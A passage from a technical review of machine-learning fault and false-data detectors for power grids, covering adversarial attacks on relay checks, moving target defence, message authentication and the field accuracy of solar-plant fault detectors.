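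Researchers have since designed attacks that are consistent with the physics of the grid. They allow only changes that correspond to another possible state of the grid, so the false readings agree with one another and the mismatch doesn't grow. This restriction limits what an attacker can achieve. The perturbation is meant to hide a larger falsification from the learned detector, but the task force reports that perturbations that hide the falsification more reliably also tend to weaken it.

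Even so, restricted attacks can work. Hoque and colleagues simulated one on a 14-bus test grid (a bus is a node where lines, generators and loads meet), using a simplified linear model of its physics. The attack cut the detector's score from 0.97 to 0.33. In a harder variant, where some lines had no meters, the detector caught only 26% of the false data. Adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples with correct labels to the training data, raised this to 53%.

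However, the attacker needs to know the grid well. False data designed with the linear model generally fails the full, nonlinear check unless the attacker knows at least half of the grid's layout. In the simulations, attackers who knew only part of the layout made large, inconsistent changes and were the easiest to catch, even easier than those who knew none of it.

Besides checking whether measurements are consistent at a single moment, defenders can check whether they imply a normal grid state. Even when demand at each bus varies independently, the physics of power flow confines most of the resulting voltage variation to a few patterns, so normal states are a small part of all physically possible states. Hoque and colleagues tested an alarm for states outside that part. On the 14-bus grid, it caught every simulated attack in their main comparison, including ones introduced very slowly.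 On a 118-bus grid, it caught 48% of the slowest attacks, compared with 14% for an older test that looks for unexpected changes over time.

Physical law thus makes the attack harder but not impossible. This is less certain for fault classifiers, because the recent experiments targeted detectors of false data. The same consistency checks could protect a control-room program that classifies PMU recordings. But a relay has to respond within milliseconds, before a control room could compare its readings with those of other substations. State estimation also uses snapshots of a grid in steady operation, which a short circuit interrupts. Relay designers would need fast local checks, such as whether the three voltages and currents at one end of a line are consistent with each other.

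### Moving target defence

Most defences harden a model once, before deployment, and the model then stays the same, so a patient attacker can keep studying it. Hoque and colleagues tried randomised smoothing, in which the detector classifies many noisy copies of the same input and takes a majority vote. This raised the score under the adaptive attack from 0.67 to 0.80, but it also produced false alarms in 9.1% of normal half-second windows, or nearly 16,000 a day if the detector ran continuously.

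Moving target defence changes the system regularly so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Chen and colleagues change both the model and the grid. For the model, they copy a trained detector several times, add random noise to each copy's weights, and retrain the copies on different data. Some copies also receive adversarial training. The copies vote, so a perturbation that fools one is less likely to fool the majority. The operator replaces the whole pool at intervals.

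The physical part uses devices that adjust a transmission line's reactance, which helps determine how power divides between routes. After an adjustment, false readings calculated for the old grid no longer fit the new one. In simulations, the pool of models alone identified up to 94.2% of attacks that could evade both the consistency check and a single learned detector. Adding reactance changes raised the figure above 99%. This result depends on the attacker knowing only the previous state of the grid and the previous base model. Chen and colleagues cite estimates that changing the reactances every few hours is often enough to keep attackers out of date.

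A fixed method for choosing reactance changes can become predictable. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, trained a generative model to propose several different sets of changes for the same conditions, so that the operator can pick one at random. On a simulated 118-bus grid, their method detected 98.54% of attacks built on the old reactances, compared with 95.69% for an established method that calculates one best set. They also tested an attacker who learned from measurements collected while the defence was running. Detection fell as the attacker collected more measurements, fastest with the established method and more slowly with random choice.

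Line reactances are normally set to keep generation cheap, and changing them raised costs by an average of $1,700 an hour on the test grid, even with Xiao and Weng's method. Xiao and Weng also assumed that a fifth of all lines had the necessary devices. Their detection rate comes with a 5% false-alarm rate, which would mean 72 false alarms a day if the check ran once a minute. Staff might tolerate that from an advisory system if they could dismiss the alarms quickly. It would be unacceptable in a detector that trips lines, for which Oelhaf and colleagues allowed one false trip in a thousand windows.

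Changing line reactance as a defence also complicates fault detection. Xiao and Weng allow changes of up to half of a line's nominal reactance, and a fault on the altered line will look different to any detector trained on the old values. Chen and colleagues retrain their detector after each change for a similar reason. A utility that adopted this defence would probably also have to retrain or retest its learned fault detectors, or the defence would cause distribution shift. Pools of varied models avoid this problem and seem easier to apply to fault classifiers, though a relay would have to run all of them within its time limit.

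### How small a change is enough?

The methods that produce attacks can also test a classifier before anyone installs it. One measure, which Cheng and colleagues took from image research, is the smallest perturbation r that changes the model's answer on a sample x, relative to the size of the sample and averaged over many samples:

ρ = average of ‖r‖ / ‖x‖

For the three-input classifier above, the size of the smallest change that brings the input to the point of being misclassified is its distance from the boundary where the score is zero. This distance is the score divided by the norm of the weights, 0.30 / 2.29 = 0.13, or about 17% of the input's norm of 0.75. A neural network's boundary is usually curved. DeepFool approximates it with a flat one, steps towards that, and repeats until the classification changes.

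The measure is useful for comparing designs, since a higher ρ is a reason to prefer one of two equally accurate classifiers. On the Eastern data, the plain ResNet-50 had a ρ of 0.0099. Arranging sensors with similar readings next to each other and adding a training penalty that limits how much information the network carries over from its input together raised ρ to 0.0245.

The robustness score can also overstate how robust a model is. DeepFool may miss a smaller perturbation that would also fool the model, so the true robustness is equal to or lower than the score. Averaging also hides the weakest cases. The 0.2% perturbation in the example above fooled the most robust of the four versions, whose averages were 2.5% in the East and 3.9% in the West. For protection, the lowest values matter more than the mean, and an engineer would want separate figures for false trips and missed trips.

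Another approach is to choose the size of the disturbance, count the classifier's errors, and repeat with larger disturbances. Martinsen, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Vulnerability Measurement of Deep Learning Methods for Cyber Defense*, did this at the US Naval Postgraduate School with a simulated microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own. Their networks received the speeds of three generators, sampled ten times over one second, and classified the grid as either operating normally or having a fault between a particular pair of generators. The team added two kinds of random noise, as well as noise that followed the model's gradient, and gradually increased the strength.

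The two kinds of random noise had nearly the same effect when their average and spread matched. Gradient noise caused clearly larger errors as its strength increased, although the network classified most samples correctly even at a strength of 0.05. Testing with random noise alone would have overstated the network's robustness. Such a test is still fair for ordinary measurement noise, but not for a failed or missing sensor, which can introduce far larger errors.

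Martinsen and colleagues also calculated the stability of prediction, the share of outputs that a disturbance shifts by less than a chosen amount. They chose 0.5 because their main networks output a number that they rounded to 0, 1, 2 or 3 to get the fault type, so a larger shift would usually change the answer. An engineer can use a curve of this share against the size of the disturbance to find how much disturbance a model tolerates before its errors pass an acceptable limit. The curve gives much the same information as ρ, for a whole set of samples at once.

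The rounding is a design flaw because fault types have no natural order. A network built for classification made fewer errors under random noise and was the best in the study. The team left it out of the harder gradient test because they considered its gradient difficult to calculate, although the other two teams routinely did this by using the gradient of the loss.

The studies also suggest that noise can be useful in training. Networks trained on noisy data did best when the training noise was slightly stronger than the test noise. For example, a network trained with a noise strength of 0.04 made its smallest errors at a test strength of 0.03.

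An adversarial search can minimise the number of inputs changed as well as the size of the change. An attacker may control only one or two sensors, in which case a larger change to a few is more realistic than a tiny change to all of them. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) counts the inputs that have to change to mislead a model that predicts voltages across a grid. It searched for conditions in which a voltage was at or below 0.90 of its nominal value, under the 0.94 limit, and the model's prediction was wrong by at least 0.04. Of 90 searches, 64 found a solution, and most of these changed no more than two inputs. Many involved generator voltages set close to their permitted minimum, which an operator could choose without any attack.

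A tester could run the same kind of search on a fault classifier, changing only the sensor readings at one substation and requiring the altered readings to agree with one another. The tester would record the smallest change that causes a false trip and the smallest that hides a fault. If either change is no larger than the sensors' normal measurement error, the classifier has too little margin to control a breaker safely.

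## A learned attack check on a line protection relay

Most of the classifiers in the attacks described so far inform staff in a control room. Researchers have also proposed placing a neural network between a protective relay and its circuit breaker. The relay compares measurements from both ends of a line, and the readings from the far end travel over a communication link where an attacker could alter them. If the neural network classifies the readings as false, it blocks the relay's command to open the breaker. This protects the relay against altered readings, but an attacker may be able to mislead the neural network too.

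### Comparing the currents at both ends

A line current differential relay relies on the fact that current entering a healthy line at one end leaves it at the other. The relay measures the current at its own end, i₁, and receives the measurement of the current at the far end, i₂, over the link. Both currents count as positive when they flow into the line, so on a healthy line they cancel. During a short circuit on the line, current usually flows towards the fault from both ends, so the sum is large.

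Instrument transformers are not perfectly accurate, so even on a healthy line the sum is rarely exactly zero, and the error grows with the current. The relay therefore compares the sum with a threshold that rises with the restraining current, i_r = |i₁| + |i₂|. Saber, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays*, simulated a relay with these settings, in kiloamperes (kA):

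- threshold = 0.05 + 0.2 × i_r, if i_r is at most 0.585
- threshold = 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.585 + 0.4 × (i_r − 0.585), if i_r is higher

The relay trips when |i₁ + i₂| reaches the threshold. If 1 kA flows through a healthy line, i₁ is 1 kA and i₂ is −1 kA. The sum is 0, the restraining current is 2 kA and the threshold is about 0.73 kA, so the relay doesn't trip. If a fault on the line draws 3 kA from one end and 1 kA from the other, the sum and the restraining current are both 4 kA. The threshold is then about 1.53 kA, so the relay trips.

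This comparison does not need a surge of fault current, so it is attractive for grids that run on inverters. In the simulated microgrid, the generators limited their fault current to 1.5 times the rated value, but a differential relay can still detect a difference between the currents at the two ends of the line.

The drawback is that the relay depends on the communications link. It must compare currents measured at the same instant, so a timing error has the same effect as a measurement error. In *Validating Secure and Reliable IP/MPLS Communications for Current Differential Protection*, Blair, Booth and colleagues (2016) connected two commercial relays to a simulated 400 kV line. These relays estimate the one-way delay as half the round trip, which is wrong if messages take longer in one direction than the other. The team calculated that, with unusually sensitive settings and a load of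 3.9 kA, a difference of about 0.65 milliseconds between the two delays would be enough to trip a healthy line. On a deliberately congested link, the relays tripped falsely in over 66% of runs. The false trips stopped once the routers compensated for the unequal delays.

That test involved no tampering. Such problems may become more common because utilities are moving from dedicated circuits to packet networks. *Dependable and Secure Line Current Differential Protection Over Packet-Based Wide-Area Networks* (Smyth, Elshafi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a challenge for relays with strict limits on delay.

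### A network that can block a trip

A differential relay trips on any pair of readings that satisfies its formula, even if the far-end reading is false. The near-end reading is much harder to falsify because it usually arrives over a short copper wire. If someone falsifies the far-end current on a healthy line, the near-end current is unaffected, whereas a real fault normally disturbs both.

In an inverter-based microgrid, a real fault may change the current only slightly, so simply comparing the current before and after is less reliable. This is the main argument for a learned check, which can use the shape of all six current waveforms (three from each end of the line).

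*Cyber Immune Line Current Differential Relays* (2024), an earlier paper Saber also worked on, proposed a check of this kind. The relay runs its usual calculation. If the result would trigger a trip, the neural network classifies a short recording of the currents as a fault or false data injection. The relay trips if the network classifies the recording as a fault; otherwise, the check blocks the trip and raises an alarm.

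If an attacker gets false data past the check, the relay trips falsely, as it would have without the check. If the check misclassifies a real fault as false data, it blocks a correct trip. The check therefore increases protection security but reduces dependability, and an engineer has to weigh this tradeoff knowing that faults will occur but attacks may not.

A check that starts only when the relay sends a trip signal also misses false data that hides a fault, because the relay then sends no signal. In *A Deep Learning-Based Cyberattack Detection Method for Transmission Line Differential Relays*, Elgamal, Eladl and colleagues propose a learned detector for both false trips and hidden faults.

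### How often the attack succeeded

Saber and colleagues simulated 25,560 faults on one line of the microgrid, varying their type, position, resistance and timing. They also generated 23,040 false data injections, each of which would trip the relay. They trained four types of network on 80% of the cases and kept the rest for testing. All four distinguished ordinary false data from faults accurately.

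The team then used the gradient method from the previous section to alter the false data in the test set to mislead each network. They changed only the far-end readings, and an attack counted as successful only if the altered data still tripped the relay. These conditions make the experiment more realistic than the earlier ones, in which the attacker could change every input.

| Network | How it processes the recording | Altered false data it still caught | Computing time |
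|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | A few plain layers of connected units | 0.26% | 0.755 ms |
| Long short-term memory network | Reads the samples in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones | 49.88% | 1.37 ms |
| Convolutional network | Looks for short patterns in the waveforms | 64.72% | 0.769 ms |
| Residual network | Many layers, with shortcuts between them | 90.2% | 1.04 ms |

The perceptron, the type of network recommended in the earlier work, was thus fooled in 99.74% of cases. The paper also gives 97.24% in a table of successful attacks and 97.44% in a test of different attack strengths. The 99.74% may include false data that the perceptron already missed before it was altered. That would fit the other results, because the perceptron was the least accurate network on ordinary data and its 99.74% and 97.24% differ by 2.5 percentage points, while the same two counts differ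 by at most 0.35 points for the other networks. The 97.44% remains unexplained, but the perceptron offered almost no protection by any of these figures.

Saber and colleagues attribute the residual network's better result to its depth and shortcuts. That is plausible, but they tried only one method of attack. Ten times as many attempts made no difference to the three stronger networks, which suggests that this method had reached its limit, though a different one might have done better.

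The changes were also larger than the paper's word "small" suggests. A single step could shift a far-end reading by half the largest value in the recording. Anyone looking at an image would notice changes of that size, but nobody looks at a relay's input before it trips. The altered currents would therefore only need to pass other automatic checks, and the simulation included none. Even a simple test for implausible waveforms might have stopped some of these attacks.

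Saber and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the link, knows how the relay works, and has a copy of the network or enough information to imitate it, perhaps with an insider's help. They present this as a worst case for testing, so the 99.74% success rate applies to an attacker who already has this access and knowledge. Real intrusions, such as the one at Polish wind and solar sites in December 2025, are better evidence of how far attackers get.

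### Training the check on the attack

Saber and colleagues then tried adversarial training. They altered false data from the training set until it fooled each network, added these examples with the correct label, and trained the network for ten more rounds. They report that all four networks then caught significantly more of the altered data and still recognised real faults accurately.

*Towards a more secure reconstruction-based anomaly detection model* (2024) tests a similar check on the differential relays that protect power transformers. Its models learn only from real faults. They compress and reconstruct each recording, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the data is false. Before adversarial training, the models detected none of the data altered to fool them. Afterwards, all four detected all 250 test samples produced by the same method as the training samples.

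The benefit did not always extend to other attack methods. After training on samples from a gradient method, two of the four models failed to generalise to samples from a method that changes the most influential readings first. Training on samples from the second method protected all four models against all three methods in the study. Protection therefore depends on the choice of training attack, and a utility cannot know which method a real attacker would use.

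Adversarial training can also make a model worse at its normal task. The simplest of the four models performed much worse on ordinary data after training on two of the methods, while the convolutional network kept a perfect score after training on any one of the three. The altered samples started as random numbers, and the procedure for generating them didn't check whether they would trip the relay. Some may have posed no threat to it, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks.

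Saber and colleagues' test avoids this weakness because an attack counted as successful only if it tripped the relay. However, they trained and tested each network with the same attack method. It is also unclear whether they generated the final test data against the original network or the retrained one. If they used the original, the result doesn't show how well the retrained network would withstand an attacker who had studied it. Hoque and colleagues' detector still missed nearly half of the false data after adversarial training.

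### Blocking a real fault

A later study from the same group shows more about how much the check reduces dependability. In *An AI-Based Supervisory Measurement Integrity Validation Layer for Cyber-Resilient AC/DC Protection*, Saber, Refae and colleagues (2026) used the same relay settings with a recurrent network, which reads the currents in sequence. On an alternating-current line, the check blocked 98.3% of false data and 0.5% of real faults. On a direct-current line, it blocked 99.17% of false data and no real faults.

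These percentages come from small test sets. The alternating-current test had about 200 faults, so 0.5% is one fault. The direct-current test had about 120, and a check that blocks none of 120 faults could still have a true error rate of up to about 2.5% at 95% confidence.

Even 0.5% may be too many, because real faults are far more common than attacks, though the tests used equal numbers of each. If one in every thousand trip signals came from an attack and the rest came from real faults, the check would block about five real faults for each attack it stopped, so most of its alarms would be false.

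Saber, Refae and colleagues consider this acceptable because slower backup protection would clear the blocked faults. But the faults that the check misclassified as attacks were mainly high-impedance ones, which draw little current, and the researchers recommend differential relays partly because other relays cannot always detect such faults. The backup may therefore be slow to clear them or may not operate at all. Before installing such a check, a utility would need to test the backup on the faults that the check tends to block.

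The group also tried a language model in *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (Saber, Jafari and colleagues, 2026). They converted a transformer relay's currents into text and trained DistilBERT, a small model, to classify them. It caught 97.62% of attacks, blocked no real faults in the main test and took less than 6 milliseconds. The best conventional network in the comparison caught 96.98%, so converting the currents to text gained less than one percentage point.

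### From one line to many

The 2025 experiment covered one relay on one simulated line. The recurrent-network study trained one check for all 32 alternating-current lines of its microgrid. Accuracy was at least 99.67% on every line, and at least 97.13% after the team added random measurement noise. The team did not test the check on data altered to fool the network, although the 2025 paper had shown that such data can be much more damaging than random noise.

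The team had also trained the shared check on examples from every line on which they tested it, so a new line could be harder. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) trained a perceptron at each of eight relay positions in a simulated 110 kV network and tested it at the other seven. Each perceptron had to detect faults anywhere in the network, a different task from recognising false data. Away from the training position, the average share of healthy windows classified as faults rose from 8.8% to 34.1%, while missed faults fell from 39.9% to 31.8%.

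The F1-score, which combines both kinds of error, hardly changed (0.730 against 0.734), so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed the problem. A learned attack check that behaved similarly on a new line might let most false data through or block many real faults without a noticeable change in its overall accuracy.

### The added delay

On a workstation, the four networks in the 2025 study took 0.755 to 1.37 milliseconds to classify a recording. The relay takes 25 to 33 milliseconds to detect a fault, so Saber and colleagues consider the extra time minimal.

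This figure covers only the computation. The networks were trained on recordings that continue for two cycles (about 33 milliseconds) after the event begins. If the relay calls for a trip after 25 milliseconds, the check must wait about 8 more milliseconds for a recording of that length. The later study's delay of about 1.2 milliseconds has a similar problem, because its recording is centred on the moment the relay picks up the event and continues for 5 milliseconds afterwards. A few extra milliseconds may still be acceptable, but the published delays probably understate the total.

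Saber and colleagues also ran a hardware-in-the-loop test, with a real-time simulation of the microgrid on one processor core and the relay and its check on another. In the case they tested, the check detected altered false data in under 2 milliseconds, so the computation is fast enough on that hardware. However, the relay was emulated in software, unlike the commercial relays in Blair and colleagues' tests, and the team left out lost messages, network delays and synchronisation errors. The omissions matter because a synchronisation error can trip a differential relay by itself, and the check can output only "fault" or "false data".

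### Authenticating the measurements

A more direct defence is message authentication, which stops anyone from altering the readings unnoticed. The devices at the two ends share a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a tag from each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the message was changed on the way, the tags don't match and the receiver discards the message. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid tag for a false reading.

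*An Introduction to MACsec for Electric Protection and Control Devices* (Gordon, Dua and colleagues, 2022) explains how the MACsec standard does this. Each message also carries a number that increases by one each time, so an attacker cannot record a genuine message and resend it later. Encryption is optional, since confirming that a reading is genuine matters more for a relay than keeping it secret.

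Blair and colleagues tested a similar system that combined authentication with encryption. It added about 20 microseconds to the delay on the link, and the relays' typical trip time stayed at 28.4 milliseconds. The learned checks' computation alone takes roughly 40 to 70 times as long as that added delay. Some of Blair's co-authors worked for Alcatel-Lucent, which made the routers in the test, but the measurement was simple and the relays came from another company. The routers handled the authentication and encryption, so older relays could use the protection without modification.

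Authentication needs maintenance too, mainly to manage keys. At 4,800 messages a second, MACsec's message counter would run out in about ten days, so the devices have to agree on a new key before then without interrupting protection. A companion protocol automates this. MACsec works only within a local network, so a link between distant substations needs either an added tunnel or a system such as the one Blair and colleagues tested.

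A reading with a valid tag can also be false, if an instrument transformer has failed or an attacker controls the device that creates the tag. In Blair and colleagues' arrangement, the routers protected the traffic between substations but not the short connection between each router and its relay. Authentication doesn't guarantee that messages arrive on time either. MACsec's companion protocol can limit how late a message may arrive, but the limit is typically two seconds, while a difference of 0.65 milliseconds was enough to cause a false trip in Blair's calculation. A false time signal could cause the same problem, and Saber, Refae and colleagues included such attacks in their training data.

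The two defences therefore overlap only partly, but authentication is the better one to install first. Unless the attacker has the key, it stops the attack that Saber and colleagues simulated, in which someone changes readings on the link, and it doesn't need to distinguish an attack from a weak fault. A learned check could then look for false readings that arrive with valid tags. At first, the check could raise alarms without blocking trips, so the utility could count how many trips it would have blocked during real faults.

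## Fault detectors in solar plants: laboratory accuracy and field conditions

Most learned detectors proposed for solar plants alert maintenance staff and leave the equipment running. They must detect faults that may change the output only slightly, while sun and cloud change it greatly throughout the day. Studies on simulated or laboratory data often report accuracies above 95%. In *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems*, Ombiro and Shibwabo (2026) compared seven models on recordings from a real roof. The best reached 84%, partly because the faulty and normal recordings were made at different times of day.

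### What the detectors measure

The cheapest inputs for a fault detector are the array's voltage and current, which the inverter already measures. *Fault Diagnosis and Quantification for Photovoltaic Arrays based on Differentiable Physical Models* (2025) points out that a detector can therefore use them in real time without expensive extra sensors. If a plant also measures the current of each string, software can compare a string with its neighbours. With sensors for temperature and irradiance (the strength of the sunlight), software can also calculate what a healthy array should be producing at that moment and use that as another reference.

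Cameras can find faults that barely affect power output. Damaged cells often run hot, and a drone with a thermal camera can photograph a large plant quickly. The images vary with the drone's flight path, the brightness and the weather, and *Enhancing the robustness of solar photovoltaic fault classification* treats this variation as the main obstacle to classifying them reliably. For a closer look, inspectors can use electroluminescence imaging, in which a current passed through a panel makes its cells glow and cracks show up as dark areas.

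Electrical measurements are harder to interpret because sunlight and temperature change them too. Hassan, Sana and colleagues (2026), in *A Compact 1D-CNN for Photovoltaic Fault Diagnosis With Leakage-Aware Validation*, simulate panels that deliver 7.41 A in full sun. A fault that removes a tenth of the current reduces it by 0.74 A in full sun, but by only 0.07 A when the sunlight is a tenth as strong, and sensor error can easily hide a drop that small. The simulated panels also lose 0.4% of their voltage for every degree of warming, so a healthy panel produces 16% less voltage when it is 40 °C hotter.

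Dust lowers the current much as thin cloud does. If dust also settles on the irradiance sensor, the detector predicts less output and may miss a real loss. Ageing panels produce a little less each year, so a detector trained on new panels may eventually classify healthy old ones as faulty. Hamza, Ali and colleagues warn in *A multi-stage review framework for AI-driven predictive maintenance and fault diagnosis* that long exposure to sunlight can also make the sensors' readings drift.

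The inverter can hide a fault. It constantly adjusts the array's voltage to get the most power out of it, which is called maximum power point tracking. After a line-to-line fault, this tracking moves the array to a new operating point, which can reduce the fault current enough to delay detection.

Shading can resemble an electrical fault, but it can also cause damage. The rest of the string can force current through a shaded cell, which then heats up instead of generating power, and this hot spot is a fire risk. In a small rooftop system, the lost output is often too slight for the owner to notice.

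### Seventeen shading episodes on a real roof

The recordings in the benchmark come from a 4 kW rooftop plant with 24 panels on the tropical island of Réunion. Researchers shaded the panels in 17 episodes and logged the type of shading, so the labels don't depend on later judgement. The inverter log has nearly three million readings, taken every 5 to 8 seconds over 559 days.

Readings a few seconds apart are almost identical. Splitting them at random between training and test data fills the test set with near-copies of training examples, which inflates the score. Ombiro and Shibwabo avoided this by keeping each episode entirely in one set. They used a sample of 20,800 readings, about a third of them from shading episodes. In each of 15 rounds, every model trained on roughly four fifths of the data and classified the rest.

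The last two columns of the results table, calculated from the paper's counts, show the share of no-fault readings that the model classified as faults and the share of fault readings that it classified as normal. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) accounts for both kinds of error. A perfect model scores 1, and a program that always outputs "no fault" scores 0, although its accuracy on this sample would be 67%.

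| Model | How it decides | Accuracy | MCC | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Many decision trees vote | 0.838 | 0.526 | 6.7% | 24.6% |
| XGBoost | Each new tree corrects the earlier ones | 0.831 | 0.522 | 7.2% | 23.9% |
| Decision tree | A short series of threshold comparisons | 0.820 | 0.500 | 10.9% | 21.8% |
| Logistic regression | A weighted sum of the inputs | 0.820 | 0.483 | 12.4% | 21.9% |
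| Support vector machine | The boundary with the widest margin between classes | 0.800 | 0.435 | 10.6% | 31.5% |
| k-nearest neighbours | The most similar training examples vote | 0.772 | 0.388 | 16.3% | 29.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | A small neural network | 0.757 | 0.387 | 17.0% | 29.0% |

The ranking is uncertain because the test included only 17 episodes. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the random forest's lead in accuracy over the bottom two models was statistically significant. The decision tree usually made no more than three threshold comparisons per reading, so an engineer could check it much like a written rule. A larger test might show that the random forest is better, but this one gives a plant owner little reason to accept a black-box model.

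The random forest tended to get a whole episode right or wrong. It recognised at least 98% of the readings in 12 episodes and 84% in another, but almost none in the remaining four. One of these four had three shaded panels, although the model recognised episodes with only one or two. It missed this one because the sunlight was weak. The plant was producing only about 217 W, and the array's voltage was 181 V, close to the median of 184 V for normal readings. Another missed episode also occurred at low output. In a third, the moving shadow may have been off the panels during the part of the recording that the researchers used.

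A second version of the model had to separate severe from milder shading, and it recognised only 15% of the severe readings. Severe shading is the kind most closely tied to the fire risk.

### What the models had learned

Ombiro and Shibwabo then checked whether the models were really detecting shading. All the fault readings in their sample fell between 10:00 and 17:00, while most of the normal recordings extended into the early morning or late afternoon. A random forest given only the time of day scored an MCC of 0.44, higher than three of the seven models had reached with all 29 inputs.

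The array's voltage alone gave an MCC of 0.72, better than any model in the main comparison. This is physically plausible because shading can push the inverter to a lower operating voltage, but midday heat also lowers the voltage. The median was 151 V for fault readings and 184 V for normal ones, a difference of 18%. Using Hassan and colleagues' figure of a 0.4% voltage loss per degree, panels about 45 °C hotter would show the same drop without any shading. Heat probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but its effect can't be separated from that of shading in these data.

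A model that has learned to associate midday with faults would raise false alarms at a plant where nobody stages faults. Ombiro and Shibwabo recommend repeating the test with normal readings taken at the same hours and in equally strong sunlight. Much of the benchmark's value comes from their publishing the code and this check along with the results. Readers of many papers with better scores cannot tell whether those models learned something similar.

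### Simulated faults

Hassan and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.95% for a small convolutional network and between 89.75% and 97.25% for their other four models. They took 39 months of weather data for Lahore, kept the 46,334 moments with enough daylight, and calculated six versions of each, one for normal operation and one for each of five faults. They kept all six versions of a moment in the same part of the data.

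The researchers simulated the faults with short formulas. For a small line-to-line fault, they multiplied the healthy voltage by 0.75 and the current by 1.05. For a broken connection, they multiplied the voltage by 0.98 and the current by 0.75. They then added a limited amount of noise. The models' inputs included the ratios of the measured voltage and current to their healthy values.

The simulation makes identifying faults much easier than it would be on a roof. Before noise is added, a small line-to-line fault produces a voltage ratio of 0.75 in any weather. The formulas for shading and faulty bypass diodes include some random variation, but the ranges of the six classes do not overlap until noise is added. The accuracy therefore depends heavily on how much noise the researchers chose to add. The simulation also uses the exact healthy voltage and current, whereas plant operators must estimate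 them with sensors that may be dirty or badly calibrated.

Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how well the models distinguish simulated faults, and that the models would need recalibration or retraining during a plant's 20 to 25 years of service. Their study and the one from Réunion used different faults, inputs and models, so the gap between 99% and 84% doesn't directly measure how much worse a model performs in the field.

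### Noise and missing readings

*Advanced Multi-Scale CNN-BiLSTM for Robust Photovoltaic Fault Detection* (2025) deliberately degraded laboratory recordings from the public dataset GPVS-Faults, making an easy version with slight noise and a hard version with much stronger noise. In the hard version, it also deleted 15% of the values, replaced 8% with outliers and made some fault types rarer.

A conventional neural network's accuracy fell from 90.69% on the easy data to 37.93% on the hard data, while the team's own, larger network fell from 95.74% to 83.25%. A random forest outperformed both on the hard data, at 91.86%, which the paper attributes to the forest's trees averaging out errors. This is a good reason to try the simpler random forest first in a plant with unreliable sensors.

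The exact figures deserve some caution. Both neural networks scored 100% on a medium-difficulty version of the data, better than on the cleaner data. The team suggests that moderate noise kept the networks from memorising their examples, but leakage between the training and test data is another possible explanation. The team cut the recordings into windows of 60 readings, each starting two readings later than the one before, and only then divided the windows into training and test data. Neighbouring windows share 58 of their 60 readings, so many test windows would have had near-copies in the training data.

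The networks also appear to have trained on data with the same kinds of damage as the test data. A detector trained only on clean recordings could do worse when a sensor first fails.

### Few labelled faults, and conditions that change

Real faults are rare, and maintenance records often describe them badly. A common way to get more fault examples is to create artificial ones by interpolating between real ones. On the Réunion data, interpolation lowered the MCC of six of the seven models, probably because the readings within each episode are nearly identical, so interpolating between them adds almost no new information.

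Another approach, described in *An unsupervised kernel norm monitoring for fault detection* (Jorry, Duma and colleagues, 2026), trains a model on normal operation, without fault examples, and raises an alarm when a short stretch of measurements departs from normal. On faults from GPVS-Faults, the method reached up to 99.1% accuracy for an inaccurate sensor and up to 98.3% for partial shading. The best of three established methods reached 93.5%.

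Each of these experiments lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, with the fault starting around the middle. Normal operation over a few seconds includes no sunset, dust or winter, so a detector trained this way would need far more data before it could tell a fault from an unusual day. (The dataset's seven fault types include failed inverter components and voltage sags but no arcs. The noise experiment lists arcs among its faults, so its scores are not good evidence about arc detection.)

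Even changing the inverter's control mode can cause distribution shift. Inverters usually draw maximum power from the array, but they can also hold its output at an intermediate level, which makes the measurements steadier. Jorry and colleagues warn that a detector tuned in one mode may not work in the other. A plant that starts limiting its output at the grid operator's request might therefore need to retest its detector, even though no equipment has changed.

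Image inspection has similar problems. In *A Self-Evolving Defect Detection Framework for Industrial Photovoltaic Systems* (2026), He, Duan and colleagues, most of whom work for the equipment maker EcoFlow, present a system that redesigns and retrains its own defect detector. It achieved an mAP50 of 91.5% on a public set of electroluminescence images but 49.5% on the company's private industrial images. mAP50 averages precision over defect types and counts a detection as correct if it overlaps the real defect enough. Industrial images tend to have lower resolution and show more varied panels, and the most dangerous defects are often the rarest.

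The EcoFlow system starts a new round of retraining for any of four reasons:

- Accuracy stays low after a routine update, for instance two percentage points below the reference for two weeks.
- New kinds of defect appear, or people have to review a growing share of the images.
- The images differ measurably from earlier ones, for example because of a new camera.
- A scheduled date arrives.

To avoid needless retraining, the system waits until several statistical warnings coincide or one persists over two evaluation periods. These rules are sensible, but He and colleagues rely on a steady supply of images that people have labelled. The owner of a small solar plant has no comparable supply of labelled data on electrical faults and may not find out that the detector has become less accurate. Automatic retraining on recent data from the plant is also risky, because the detector could learn to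 treat an unnoticed fault or falsified readings as normal.

### Ten faults among 110 alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if faults are rare enough. Suppose a plant monitors 100 strings for 100 days, or 10,000 string-days, and faults occur on 10 of those string-days. A detector that finds 99% of faults (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 1% of fault-free string-days would produce about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones.

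- Real alarms: 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10
- False alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

Staff receive about 110 alarms, of which only about 10 (9%) are real, even though the detector classifies about 99% of string-days correctly. If each check takes half an hour, staff spend about 50 hours examining healthy strings and 5 hours on faulty ones.

Besides wasting hours, false alarms can delay the repair of real faults. A technician who finds nothing wrong at ten strings out of eleven has good reason to put off the next visit, even if the next alarm is real. Operators may also raise the alarm threshold to get fewer alarms, which lowers recall. A detector with excellent test scores can therefore protect the plant less well than a cruder one whose alarms people take seriously.

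Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, so half of all alarms would be real. Waiting for the same alarm on two consecutive days could achieve this if the errors are random, but it doesn't filter out errors that recur, such as those caused by a chimney's shadow every afternoon. A second source of evidence, such as a thermal image, is more likely to remove recurring errors, but it adds a delay.

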